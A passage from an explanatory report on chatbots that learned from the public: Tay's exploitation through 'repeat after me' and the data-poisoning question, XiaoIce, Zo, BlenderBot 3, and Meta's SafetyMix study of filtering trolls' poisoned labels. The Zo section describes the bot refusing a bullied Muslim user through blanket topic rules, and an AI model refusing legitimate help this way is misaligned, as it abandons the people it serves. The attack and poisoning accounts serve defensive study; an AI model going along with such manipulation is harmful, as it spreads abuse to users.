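No Microsoft employee appears to have publicly explained the mechanism since Lee's post, unless the anonymous commenter really did work on Tay. The closest thing to a later company account is in the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems. Microsoft produced it with other organisations, including MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*, Microsoft drew on its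 experience with Tay for the catalogue.

The catalogue's *Case Studies Page* states that Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data. It claims that ordinary users coordinated to exploit this feedback loop and poisoned the data, which led Tay to generate more offensive material. The entry gives no technical details and cites only Lee's post and the IEEE Spectrum article.

The matrix later became ATLAS, which MITRE describes as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, drawn from real attacks and realistic demonstrations. The ATLAS entry on Tay names 4chan users as the attackers and Microsoft as the organisation that reported the case. It is more specific than the earlier catalogue, saying that attackers used the "repeat after me" function to skew Tay's dataset towards abusive language, which Tay then repeated unprompted to innocent users.

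MITRE's ATLAS classifies this as *Poison Training Data*, which it defines as modifying the data an AI model uses or the labels on that data. The classification is correct only if Tay stored or trained on what its users sent. Merely repeating users' messages does not meet the definition, and neither does offensive material that Microsoft collected before the launch, unless someone had planted it.

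The public evidence does not establish that Tay learned from its attackers. Thomas looked for the effect that ATLAS describes, in which dictated text comes back later, and did not find it. IEEE Spectrum had written that Tay internalised the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted, for example to someone who "innocently" asked about Gervais. The ATLAS entry uses very similar wording, so its claim about innocent users probably rests on that one reply. Microsoft's involvement gives the poisoning label some credibility, because the company's security staff could have asked the people who built Tay. But the entry cites no internal evidence, and MITRE would do better to describe the poisoning as suspected.

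In July 2026, an Israeli security think tank, INSS (2026), still listed Tay first among prominent real-world cases of data poisoning.

### What would have prevented each failure

If echoing caused most of the damage, Microsoft could have prevented that damage by deleting one rule or by filtering the text that Tay repeated. Stopping Tay from learning would not have prevented that damage. Thomas suspected that the rules contained other hidden features that the trolls had not found, so the engineers would have needed to check every rule.

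To prevent reuse, Microsoft would have had to control what Tay learned and from whom. Hammond mentioned possible fixes, including stopping the bot from learning from a single user or from using newly learned material in public. The first would have helped the Hacker News developer, whose bot had picked up racism from one person, but it would not have stopped a crowd from 4chan. The second would have kept the learned abuse off Tay's public timeline, though Tay could still have used it in private messages. Hammond also proposed that Tay name its source whenever it tweeted a newly learned "fact". He thought this would shame the trolls into stopping, but anonymous trolls might have enjoyed the credit. The episode gives developers direct evidence against training a chatbot on unfiltered messages from the public only if Tay reused its users' language.

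If the problem was the original data, Microsoft needed to clean it before the launch. Keeping trolls away would have made Tay less likely to repeat the offensive material, but ordinary users could still have triggered it by accident. Merity suggested removing anything that discussed Hitler, since a public relations department would not want its human staff tweeting about him. This would also have removed harmless remarks about history, but a bot built to tell jokes probably didn't need them.

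Even without knowing the cause, Microsoft could have reduced the harm by checking Tay's tweets before they were posted. In Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*, the AI expert Azeem Azhar suggested human moderation at first, a blacklist of terms or a narrower range of replies. A blacklist would have caught many of the worst tweets, including those that echoed users, but it would probably have missed the tweet that called feminism a cult, since neither word is offensive on its own.

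## XiaoIce and Zo, Microsoft's chatbots before and after Tay

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014, before Tay, and replaced Tay in English with Zo in December 2016. XiaoIce is an especially useful comparison because its developers have described how it reused its conversations on a very large scale, while nobody has shown that Tay reused what people typed.

### How XiaoIce picked its replies

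The fullest account of XiaoIce is *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), by Zhou, Li and colleagues, all of whom worked at Microsoft. XiaoIce, whose name means "Little Ice", had the persona of an 18-year-old girl. Microsoft built it as a companion and judged it largely by how long people kept talking to it. By July 2018 it had 660 million subscribed users in five countries. Its conversations averaged 23 turns, compared with 9 for conversations between people in Microsoft's study.

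Suppose a user who has been discussing a song types "Never heard of that". The program first rewrites the message so that it makes sense on its own, with the song's title in place of "that". It also estimates the user's mood and intentions. It then gathers possible replies from three sources:

- A database of messages paired with the replies that followed them, which the program searches much as Cleverbot does, taking up to 400 replies.
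- A neural network, which Microsoft added in 2017 and which composes up to 20 replies word by word.
- A collection of sentences from public lectures and news reports, which supplies up to 400 more and covers subjects that people rarely chat about.

A ranking program scores each candidate reply on how well it fits the message, the conversation so far and XiaoIce's persona. Microsoft trained the program on 50,000 dialogues in which people had scored replies 0 if they were likely to end the conversation, 1 if they were acceptable and 2 if they were likely to delight the user. For someone with a stomach ache, "Exercise is good for your health" scored 0 and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" scored 2. XiaoIce then randomly picks a reply to send from those that score above a set threshold.

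If no candidate reply is good enough, or the user's message contains something improper, XiaoIce sends a line that Microsoft's staff wrote in advance, such as "let us talk about something else".

### How much came from past conversations

Microsoft first filled the paired database from social networks, forums and the comments on news sites. After the launch it also saved XiaoIce's conversations with users, which had produced more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. By then, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations.

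Microsoft filtered the pairs before XiaoIce could use them. It kept only those with an empathetic reply that suited the persona, and removed personal information, garbled text, spelling mistakes and "inappropriate content". Zhou and colleagues do not define inappropriate content or report how much of it the filters missed. They also do not say how soon a new conversation could enter the database, though a delay of even a day would have given staff a chance to notice an attack.

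It is also unclear whose words XiaoIce was reusing, because the paper's description fits two kinds of saved pair. A pair might consist of a user's message and XiaoIce's answer. XiaoIce would then be reusing its own earlier reply, and the user's message would only help it decide when to do so. An insult in that message would affect the search, but XiaoIce would not repeat it. Or a pair might consist of XiaoIce's line and the user's answer, as in Cleverbot, in which case XiaoIce could repeat one person's words to another.

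The neural network also learned by imitating the paired database, so users' conversations could affect XiaoIce's weights as well as its reply store. The stored replies were better than the network's, which gave Microsoft a good reason to keep saving conversations. In a test with human judges, 35% of the replies from the database scored 0, compared with 67% of those from the network. When the ranking program could choose between the two sources, 23% scored 0.

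XiaoIce drew on its users' conversations for years without a scandal comparable to Tay's. This is strong evidence against the simplest lesson people draw from Tay, that a chatbot will turn abusive if it learns from the public. Even if XiaoIce mostly recycled its own replies, those replies came from exchanges with the public, and Microsoft relied on filters to decide which to keep.

### Why XiaoIce fared better

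XiaoIce's developers, Zhou and colleagues, credit their carefully cleaned databases and hand-written fallback lines with preventing offensive replies. But Peter Lee said that Tay had a lot of filtering too, so it matters which text the filters covered. Tay's "repeat after me" command let users put words straight into its tweets. In XiaoIce, a candidate reply that merely repeated the user's message was a cue to change the subject. This describes XiaoIce in 2018, however, and Microsoft may have added the check after Tay.

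Another possible reason XiaoIce was safer is that many people talked to it in private, where a bad reply reaches only one person. But trolls could still have found an audience. Within 72 hours of the launch, users had added XiaoIce to 1.5 million group chats. It also ran on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and by August 2015 users had published more than 6 million of their conversations with it.

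The kind of audience may still have mattered. XiaoIce could comment on photographs using remarks Microsoft had collected from social networks, and Zhou and colleagues found that those exchanged between friends, classmates and coworkers were of good quality. People in a group chat usually know one another, whereas anyone could write to Tay on Twitter.

Chinese censorship may also have helped. In August 2017, the Chinese company Tencent removed XiaoIce from its chat app, where the bot was called XiaoBing. Fortune (2017), citing the Financial Times, reported that the bot had said its "China dream is to go to America". The Chinese dream is a slogan of President Xi Jinping. Tencent also removed BabyQ, another company's bot, which had answered no when asked if it loved the Communist Party.

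XiaoBing's answer contained no abusive language, so a filter for insults would have let it through. It may have been an old joke from a forum or an earlier conversation, but Fortune did not trace its source. The incident suggests Microsoft had a strong incentive to keep XiaoIce away from politics in China. Censorship can also make a bot's record look cleaner than it is, and the evidence of XiaoBing's answer came from screenshots on another website.

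Microsoft also ran versions of XiaoIce under other names in Japan, India, Indonesia and the United States, where censorship in China cannot account for its record. Zhou and colleagues report no scandal there, but they also leave out Tencent's removal of the bot in China, so the lack of other failures in their account is weak evidence that there were none.

XiaoIce may also have been lucky in its users. There are no known reports of an organised attack on it, though some individuals were rude. In one conversation that its developers published, a user called XiaoIce a liar and it replied, "I am a kind liar." An organised group would have been a harder test. Its large database would have given little protection, because a troll could plant a reply to an unusual question, and XiaoIce would find few competing replies when the next person asked it.

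Another chatbot, Mitsuku, reportedly survived such attacks. Lauren Kunze ran Pandorabots, the company behind it. She said in *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, a 2018 Quartz opinion piece about Zo, that trolls had organised on 4chan several times to corrupt Mitsuku and had always failed. Mitsuku could remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything it learned before the bot could use it with everyone. Kunze had an interest in praising her own product, and the article gave no details of the attacks. If her account is right, developers can protect a bot from organised trolling by checking what it learns.

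Careful selection is therefore the best-supported explanation for XiaoIce's record. But XiaoIce relied mainly on automatic filters, not a supervisor who approved each new line, and nobody has published a test of those filters against a coordinated attack.

### Zo and the subjects it refused

Microsoft continued to have chatbots learn from users after Tay. ITPro's *Microsoft reveals Zo chatbot as follow-up to Tay* reported that Zo learned about language from real conversations, as Tay had. In 2018 a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to Quartz that Zo learned from people. The spokesperson mentioned more than 100 million conversations but did not explain whether those conversations changed the bot's weights or a store of replies. eWeek cited a report that Microsoft had apparently based Zo on XiaoIce. If so, Zo may have reused its conversations the way XiaoIce did.

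The visible changes were in where Zo ran and what it would discuss. At first it was available only by invitation on the messaging app Kik. By 2018 it was also on Facebook Messenger, Skype, GroupMe and Twitter. It had the persona of a teenage girl who played games, sent animated pictures and gushed about celebrities.

Zo avoided politics, religion and the Middle East. When someone asked about Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election, it replied, "People can say some awful things when talking politics so I don't discuss." If a user persisted, it ended the conversation, sometimes with "like im better than u bye." Fortune (2016) took Zo's refusal to discuss politics as a precaution against another Tay.

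### What it cost to block a word

The Quartz writer chatted with Zo for more than a year and found that certain words made it refuse to engage, whatever else the message contained. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo answered, "ugh, i hate that that's happening to you. what happened?" When she added that she was bullied for being Muslim, it answered, "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion".

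A rule of this kind costs a developer little, works predictably, and denies trolls the shocking reply they want. But a rule triggered by a single word treats an attack on Muslims and a Muslim's request for help the same way. A bot that Microsoft had presented as a friend tells the user asking for help that her religion is an unwelcome subject. Zo could have given the sympathetic answer without mentioning Islam, but the word "Muslim" overrode the rest of her message.

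The rules also treated religions differently. Zo dismissed a remark about a song at the user's bar mitzvah, a Jewish coming-of-age ceremony. When the user mentioned going to church on Sunday, it replied, "sure, but I have to go to work after." Microsoft would not explain the difference. The writer noticed that nearly all the blocked subjects matched abuse that trolls had got Tay to produce. Microsoft may therefore have built the list from Tay's failures, which would mean that Zo avoided the groups Tay had insulted.

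These examples come from one person's conversations, not a systematic test. But she got similar refusals for the same words over many months while Zo's ordinary conversation improved, which suggests that the refusals came from fixed rules and not from anything Zo had learned. Shortly after she contacted Microsoft, Zo became a little milder about some words. When someone mentioned Jews or Arabs, it tried to change the subject, but it still left if the user pressed on.

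The rules did not keep Zo off religion entirely. In 2017 it told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent" and commented on the capture of Osama bin Laden. A rule that looks for words in users' messages can miss a remark the bot makes unprompted. Microsoft said it had taken action to stop such answers. According to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits*, the company also said that nobody had made an organised attempt to corrupt Zo. The remark could have come from users, as the headline implies, or equally from the original data, as with Tay's reply about Ricky Gervais.

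A developer could reduce both kinds of error with a safety classifier that judges whole messages and checks the bot's replies as well as the user's. The classifier would still make mistakes. As the Quartz writer pointed out, "We're all Jews here" is a casual remark and "They're all Jews here" may be antisemitic, and even people can find such cases hard to judge.

### Microsoft's 2018 guidelines

In November 2018 Microsoft drew on its experience to publish *Responsible bots* (2018), ten guidelines to help developers of conversational AI build bots that people can trust. Lili Cheng, the company's vice president for conversational AI, announced them in a blog post (Microsoft, 2018). She urged companies to think about how people would use a bot and to take steps to prevent abuse, and she recommended Microsoft's own software for detecting offensive text.

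The fourth guideline, on misuse, advises developers to "limit the surface area for norms violations", according to the developer news site DevClass. This means giving a bot fewer chances to say something unacceptable, so a bot that takes pizza orders should stay away from race, gender, religion and politics. Pizza customers lose nothing by this, but the advice is much harder to apply to a companion like Zo. The guideline also recommends machine learning and keyword filters so that a bot can recognise sensitive messages and "respond appropriately" to them, which Zo had failed to do for a user even after recognising the word "Muslim".

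Microsoft's *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms*, an undated training page on the same guideline, warns developers to expect malicious, anonymous users. It calls open-ended conversation high-risk because such conversation requires a large investment in content and "substantial monitoring". It advises developers to start with broad filters, apply them to both users' messages and the bot's replies, and adjust them as they learn how people use the bot. The page argues that companies should never leave moderation entirely to software.

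The advice on learning from users is brief. The training page suggests that users should be able to report abuse and that the bot should learn from the reports. Microsoft's 2019 follow-up post, *Building responsible and trustworthy conversational AI*, gives an example from the company's marketing department. An assistant that emailed potential customers passed any message it could not interpret to a member of staff, who could then pick out key phrases to train it for similar cases. A person therefore decided what the bot would learn, as with Mitsuku.

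Windows Report's *Microsoft publishes guidelines for developers building digital assistants* presents the limits on sensitive topics partly as a way to stop a bot learning bad behaviour from customers, a reason Cheng's post does not give. Limiting what a bot will discuss does not control what it learns unless the developer also keeps the blocked conversations out of its training data.

Cheng credited the lessons behind the guidelines to Microsoft's work on projects including Zo and the voice assistant Cortana, but she did not mention Tay. Neither the training page nor the 2019 post names it. DevClass noted Cheng's omission and remarked that Microsoft had itself gone against many of the recommendations with Tay.

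## BlenderBot 3's public release in August 2022

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website on Friday 5 August 2022. By then, its researchers had spent more than three years testing whether a chatbot improves when it trains on what people say to it. Meta published the bot's design, its training data and a plan to train later versions on the public's conversations, whereas Microsoft never explained how Tay or Zo learned from their users.

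### The self-feeding chatbot and LIGHT

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot". The program estimated from the wording of each message whether the user was satisfied. If so, the message became an example for the bot to imitate. A message such as "What are you talking about?" suggested a mistake, so the bot asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" The researchers used the answers to train the model on a second task, predicting what correction a user would give. They retrained the bot periodically rather than during conversations.

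In tests, the bot had to pick from 20 replies the one a person had actually given. After training on 20,000 examples from conversations between people, it chose correctly 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 imitated messages and 60,000 corrections raised this to 39.7%. When the bot started with 131,000 examples, the same additions raised its score only from 44.7% to 46.3%.

Training the bot on 20,000 corrections helped about as much as having it imitate 60,000 messages. When the researchers also had it imitate dissatisfied users, its accuracy fell by about a point. Training it on its own replies did much more damage, even when they kept only replies that seemed to have pleased the user.

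All these users were paid workers with no obvious reason to make the bot offensive, though some gave poor replies or misunderstood the task. Hancock and colleagues did not filter the conversations.

Shuster and colleagues used the LIGHT fantasy game to test a bot that learned by imitating members of the public. Over three versions, the bot's accuracy at picking a player's real line from 20 options rose from 81.6% to 84.6% and then 87.6%. Training on the game's conversations had a smaller effect on players, raising the share who went on to another round by 1.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.7.

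The game also scored how well each player acted their part. Conversations with low scores taught the bot less, but leaving them out of the training data made it slightly worse. The scores measured how well a line fitted the scene, not whether the player was hostile. Players used the word "stab" 8.5 times as often as the paid workers had, and "hug" 3.7 times as often. A threat to rob someone is in character for a thief in a game, but would be alarming from a digital assistant. LIGHT is therefore good evidence that a bot can improve by imitating willing members of the public, but weak evidence that this is safe for a general chatbot.

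### How BlenderBot 3 wrote a reply

Shuster and colleagues built the largest version of BlenderBot 3 on OPT-175B, a language model that Meta had already released. They trained it further on about 4 million examples, mostly from existing question-answering and conversation datasets. One dataset contained the LIGHT players' conversations, so BlenderBot 3 had learned a little from the public before its launch.

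A single model carried out nearly all the steps in writing a reply. A code in its context told it which step to perform:

1. It decided whether the user's message called for a web search, and whether it called for something from the stored memory.
2. For a search, it wrote a query, which the system sent to a search engine called Mojeek. The model then copied out a relevant passage from the results.
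3. For a memory, it picked an entry that it had saved earlier.
4. If it needed neither, it picked out a subject that had already come up in the conversation.
5. It wrote its reply using the conversation and whatever it had just found.

Copying a passage was meant to stop the model from making up facts, but the model could still misread the passage. In a conversation about Coney Island, the bot brought up the Thunderbolt, a roller coaster it had found through Wikipedia, but missed the source's statement that the ride stopped running in 1982. Users could click on any of the bot's messages to see what it had searched for and which passage it had used. They could also read the memories it had saved from their conversation.

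### Safety checks, feedback and consent

Before the website displayed a reply, a safety classifier checked it and a second program compared it with a list of suspect words. Both also checked the user's messages. If either found a problem in a reply or a message, the bot changed the subject. It had prepared answers for self-harm and for medical subjects such as covid. The checks covered the bot's final text, whatever its source, so they would also have applied to an insult that a user had told it to repeat.

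When Shuster and colleagues tested the model without these checks, automatic tools classified 1.1% of its replies to safe messages as unsafe. For messages that people had written to provoke a bot, the figure was 27.8%, compared with 16.1% for the first BlenderBot. The team also warned that people could still get past the finished system's filters, and published examples.

Users could give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A thumbs down opened a menu of reasons:

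- off topic or ignoring the user
- nonsensical or incorrect
- rude or inappropriate
- spam or advertising
- something else

The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, much as the self-feeding chatbot had.

Only adults in the United States could use the site. They had to acknowledge that the bot was for research and entertainment and might say untrue or offensive things, and promise not to provoke it into offensive statements on purpose. Meta planned to publish selected conversations after removing identifying details, but users could untick a box to keep theirs out.

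### Which kind of feedback helps most

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) describes FITS, a study to find out what feedback to collect. The researchers first asked 152 people what they would want from a chatbot that could search the web, and got 1,108 tasks, such as finding recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. Paid workers then tried the tasks with several bots in more than 14,000 conversations and gave feedback on every reply.

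The workers rated each reply good or bad and described what was wrong with the bad ones. They also identified and corrected the step that had failed. They wrote a better query if the bot had searched for the wrong thing, selected the right passage if it had overlooked something useful in the results, and wrote a better reply for any other fault.

The researchers retrained two bots, BlenderBot 2 and a newer system called SeeKeR, on different kinds of feedback. They then had paid workers hold new conversations with the bots and measured the share of replies that had nothing wrong with them.

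| Feedback used in training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Comments on what was wrong | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good or bad ratings | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better replies written by workers | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the step that failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections and ratings together | 47.0% | 59.1% |

The rows with ratings show results for Director, the best of the three methods Xu and colleagues tried for learning from ratings. With Director, the model estimates how likely each possible next word is and whether it would fit a reply that people rate as good. It combines the two estimates to choose the word.

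BlenderBot 3 did better than any of these systems, with 64.8% good replies. OPT-175B, the model it was built on, scored 43.0% when the researchers put a few worked examples of each step in its context. BlenderBot 3 had trained on many other conversations as well as the workers' corrections, so the feedback doesn't explain the whole difference.

Xu and colleagues thought that asking unpaid users to correct the bot's search queries could drive them away, and that a quick rating or an ordinary comment might suit the public better. Meta's website accordingly relied on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and short comments. These were easier for users, but Meta gave up the corrections that had helped most in the study. Xu and colleagues also warned that hostile users might teach a model misinformation or toxic behaviour, a risk they had not tested with their paid workers.

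### A bot that did not learn on the spot

Many people thought BlenderBot 3 learned continuously from its conversations. Silicon Republic's *Meta's new AI chatbot thinks Trump is still US president* (2022) said it could learn from previous conversations. Government Technology's quiz item *How long did it take for Meta's new chatbot to start spewing misinformation* answered "One weekend". It explained that Meta had released the bot on Friday to learn from the public, and that by Monday it was making false statements. Readers could easily conclude that the public had taught it to make them.

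According to the first footnote of the technical report, Meta planned to train new versions of BlenderBot 3 in batches and did not update the model as people talked to it. Shuster and colleagues also wrote that nobody should release a model trained on the new conversations until researchers had studied how the training affected its safety.

Meta's publicity contributed to the misunderstanding. In the launch post, Shuster and colleagues wrote that "as more people interact with the model, the more it learns from its experiences". This was true of their experiments, in which they used mostly paid workers and retrained the model between rounds, but not of the website. The post also presented Director as part of the approach behind BlenderBot 3, although according to the technical report the released version did not use it yet.

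The bot's stored memory may have added to the confusion, since it could bring up things that a user had mentioned earlier.

### The first figures from the public

In the technical report, Shuster and colleagues give results from an early trial on the website, for which Meta found users through a small advertising campaign. The largest model sent 9,197 messages. Users marked 0.16% of these (about 15) as rude or inappropriate, 1.15% as off topic and 1.10% as nonsensical or incorrect, and gave 4% a thumbs up. A smaller version with 3 billion weights sent 15,088 messages, of which users marked 0.04% (about six) as rude.

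In its launch announcement, Meta reported that users had flagged "only 0.16%" of replies, but it left out the number of messages. The figure probably understates the problem, because users gave no feedback on about 93% of the largest model's messages. Some may have closed the page after seeing a rude reply, while others may have enjoyed it or deliberately provoked it.

To check the users' ratings, the team had paid workers judge a sample of the smaller model's messages that users had rated. The workers agreed with 79% of the thumbs down and 70% of the thumbs up. The team counted a message as disliked if at least one of three workers disliked it, which made agreement more likely on a thumbs down and less likely on a thumbs up. The 30% disagreement on thumbs up may therefore reflect this rule as much as bad ratings from users.

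By majority vote, the workers also judged 31% of the users' messages to be bad. They classed 42% of those, or about 13% of all user messages, as rude or inappropriate. They sorted the smaller model's bad messages in the same way and found none that were rude.

A bot trained to imitate every message from these users would have had many rude examples to learn from. But people who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more, so a developer might be able to identify the worst users and leave out their messages. Meta's researchers tested this idea in a separate study of what they called trolls and helpers.

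### The first weekend

The launch brought in far more people, including reporters, and many of them asked the bot about Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to Information Age (2022), it told one user, "I don't really like him at all", and called him "too creepy and manipulative". The Conversation reported another answer: "His company exploits people for money and he doesn't care." The bot told other users that he was a good businessman or a very smart man.

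The bot also made false claims about the 2020 US presidential election. It told a *Wall Street Journal* reporter that Donald Trump was still president and "always will be", according to ITPro Today. When the technology blogger Gruber (2022) asked who had won, it replied, "Trump did, but only because of voter fraud," and added that it had been at home eating pizza when he was elected.

The antisemitic replies drew the most serious criticism. The bot called it "not implausible" that Jewish people controlled the economy. Hearing (2022) reported such stereotypes in Fortune on 8 August, in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*. In The Algemeiner's *Meta’s Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Spews ‘Unacceptable’ Antisemitic Conspiracy Theory* (2022), Rabbi Abraham Cooper of the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation, called it "simply unacceptable" that Meta had not taken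 steps from the beginning to keep "the haters" off its new technology.

Joelle Pineau, who ran fundamental AI research at Meta, answered the critics on 8 August in a note that the company added to the launch post by Shuster and colleagues. She wrote that it was "painful to see some of these offensive responses" but that developers needed public demonstrations to build robust systems. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations, containing 260,000 messages from the bot. Users had flagged 0.11% of its replies as inappropriate, a slightly lower share than in the trial. If that share applies to all 260,000 messages, users flagged nearly 300. Only a quarter of participants had given any feedback.

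Pineau's defence resembled Peter Lee's argument after Tay that developers had to test AI in public, but Meta, unlike Microsoft, did not take its bot down. When JNS (2022), a Jewish news service, tried the bot on 11 August, its many contradictory and incomprehensible answers again included the claim that Trump was president.

In *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, Meyer (2022) contrasted this with Microsoft's rapid withdrawal of Tay. He observed that companies now treated offensive replies as a necessary part of training AI, and thought this "fair enough" because Meta was trying to make the bot safer. He was less happy that only people in the United States could use it. This probably spared Meta legal trouble in countries such as Germany, where he lived, but it could also leave later versions with an American bias.

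Meta was in a better position than Microsoft to leave its bot running. It had warned people about offensive replies before they started chatting, and the website showed each reply only to the person using the bot, although Meta might later release the conversation for research. Tay had posted its replies directly to Twitter, where people who had never agreed to take part could see them.

### Why users had not corrupted the bot

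Meta had not yet trained BlenderBot 3 on the public's conversations when it gave the replies that caused the scandal, so those replies are not evidence that the public had corrupted it. The bot's weights had not changed since the launch. In her note that Monday, Pineau still described the 70,000 conversations as something the company "will use" to improve the bot.

Some of BlenderBot 3's false or offensive replies came at the start of a conversation, which makes it less likely that users had steered the bot with earlier messages left out of the screenshots. Users can steer a bot this way without changing its weights. Insider's reporter had just opened a new chat when the bot named Trump as the current president. The Media Leader's *Meta’s new AI chatbot spouts offensive speech* (2022) shows a screenshot posted by the *Wall Street Journal*'s Jeff Horwitz, who said it came from "a fresh browser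 and a brand new conversation". Such a conversation should contain no earlier messages or saved memories to explain the reply. The timing also suggests that the public was not the cause, since the bot's opinions of Zuckerberg were on Twitter on the day of the launch.

The more likely sources are the text Meta trained the model on and the web pages the bot found. The part of its answer to Insider about Trump being elected to a four-year term in 2016 reads like an old reference article. Shuster and colleagues had found that the bot tended to copy from search results, including outdated ones. The reply about voter fraud and pizza looks more like an imitation of an online argument, and the model's training data included many such arguments from Reddit. Anyone who received such a reply could have clicked on it to see whether it came from a search.

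BlenderBot 3 could also have given contradictory opinions about Mark Zuckerberg without learning them from users. People asked about him in different ways, and the largest model generated its words partly at random, so even the same question could produce different answers.

Meta's filters were poorly suited to catching some of these replies. The claim that Trump was still president contains no insult, so a classifier trained to recognise toxic comments was unlikely to block it. The remark about Jews and the economy was offensive but politely worded.

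The search feature gave the public one way to influence the bot without retraining. Someone could have published a false claim on a web page, and the bot might have found the page and repeated the claim. This would have differed from users teaching the bot through conversation, because the person would not have needed to talk to it.

Outsiders could also investigate BlenderBot 3 in a way they never could with Tay. Meta let anyone download the two smaller versions, and researchers could apply for the largest. They could ask a copy that had never been used by the public about Zuckerberg or the election, and compare its answers with those reported in the news.

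## Experiments with hostile users as teachers

Meta planned to train later versions of BlenderBot 3 on the public's conversations, but in an early sample about one user message in eight was rude or inappropriate. The company needed a way to learn only from honest users. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to do this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, a companion study to the BlenderBot 3 report. They called honest users helpers and hostile or careless ones trolls. Tay had made the problem famous, and this study appears to be the first systematic attempt to solve it.

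### The SafetyMix test

Ju and colleagues built a test called SafetyMix, in which they trained a safety classifier instead of a chatbot. Simulated users supply messages and label each one safe or unsafe. The classifier learns from these labels, and the researchers then count its mistakes on other messages whose correct labels they know.

The messages came from a set of 30,000 that paid workers had written for an earlier study. Half were in ordinary language, and half were deliberately hard for a computer to judge, such as insults without swear words. About a tenth were unsafe. Each simulated user got around ten messages, and the researchers decided how honestly that user would label them. They used only 200 training messages at a time because more would have made the task too easy.

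In the main test, half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. About 40% of all the labels were therefore wrong. The error rate gives equal weight to the safe and unsafe classes, so a classifier that called every message safe would have an error rate of 50%, even though nine-tenths of the test messages were safe.

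The classifier's error rate was 4% when it learned only from helpers and 31% when it also learned from trolls. The researchers knew which examples came from trolls, so they could test the effect of a perfect filter by removing them all. This lowered the error rate to 8%. It stayed above 4% because the classifier had fewer examples left to learn from.

### Filtering by example and by user

A real developer doesn't know who the trolls are and has to guess from the data. Ju and colleagues first tried filtering by example, which judges each labelled message separately. They divided the training messages into groups and, for each group, trained a model on all the others and used it to predict the group's labels. They dropped any message whose predicted label differed from the user's, then trained the final classifier on the rest. Its error rate was 19%, compared with 23% when they reversed the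 suspicious labels instead of dropping the messages.

Trolls tend to reoffend, so filtering by user also takes into account what else the same person has sent. Shuster and colleagues pointed out in the BlenderBot 3 report that most research on unreliable labels had ignored this. The simplest version drops everything from a user whose labels differ from the predictions too often. This gave an error rate of 23%, worse than dropping single examples, partly because even the trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly. The best filter dropped the worst users completely and then dropped suspicious examples from everyone else, which brought the error rate down to 12%.

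Another version gives each example a score and drops those below a threshold:

score = αf + (1 − α)g

Here f is the model's predicted probability that the user's label is right, and g is the average of f over the same user's other examples. The developer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1, to set how much the example itself counts compared with the user's record.

Suppose two users each submit a label that the model gives an uncertain f of 0.55, and α is 0.5. If the first user's other labels average 0.2, the score for that user's label is 0.275 + 0.1, or 0.375. If the second user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.275 + 0.45, or 0.725. With a threshold of 0.5, the developer would drop the first user's label and keep the second's, although both have the same f.

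In Ju and colleagues' formula, this method becomes the same as filtering by example when α is 1. They write that this happens when α is 0, but at 0 the score depends only on the user's record. The remark is probably a slip, and it does not affect the error rates they report for SafetyMix.

They also tested several other kinds of troll, always mixed half and half with helpers. The table gives the classifier's error rates.

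| Who supplied the data with the helpers | No filter | Dropping by example | Dropping by user and example | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (helpers only) | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Trolls, who flip 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master trolls, who do the same with harder messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls, who often label at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe trolls, who call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
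| Unsafe trolls, who call everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls, who send only hard, unsafe messages and call them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined filter caught 83% of the examples it was meant to catch, but 46% of what it removed should have stayed. Losing that much good data is a serious problem when there are only 200 examples. A company with millions of conversations could tolerate the loss more easily, as long as the good examples it lost were not all of one kind.

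### When trolls call abuse safe

Most of the filters raised the error rate against gaslight trolls, which was 21% without a filter. The three filters that took the user into account raised it to between 28% and 38%, and the two that dropped or reversed single examples raised it to around 30%. The only method that left it at 21% removed no examples and instead adjusted the training targets towards the classifier's own predictions.

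If a tenth of the helpers' 100 messages were unsafe, the training data contained about ten unsafe messages with the right label and about 100 with the wrong one. A model trained on this data would tend to label unsafe messages as safe. Its labels would then match the trolls', and the helpers' few correct warnings would be treated as mistakes. This helps explain why filtering by example found only 12% of the trolls' examples, and why most of what it removed was good.

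Removing whole users took out 63% of the gaslight trolls' examples and no good ones, yet it produced the highest error rate, 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the data contained no hard, unsafe messages with correct labels. But this was also true after perfect removal, which brought the error rate down to 5%. The trolls may also have raised the error rate by influencing the filter's settings, which the researchers chose using a small set of messages labelled by the same mixture of users.

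This failure matters because ordinary chatbot users behave more like gaslight trolls than like other trolls. Users don't label their messages, so a developer who trains a bot to imitate them treats every message as acceptable unless something marks it otherwise. Someone who types an insult has in effect labeled it "safe". Ju and colleagues noticed the same problem in the conversations from BlenderBot 3's website.

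### A check on BlenderBot 3's users

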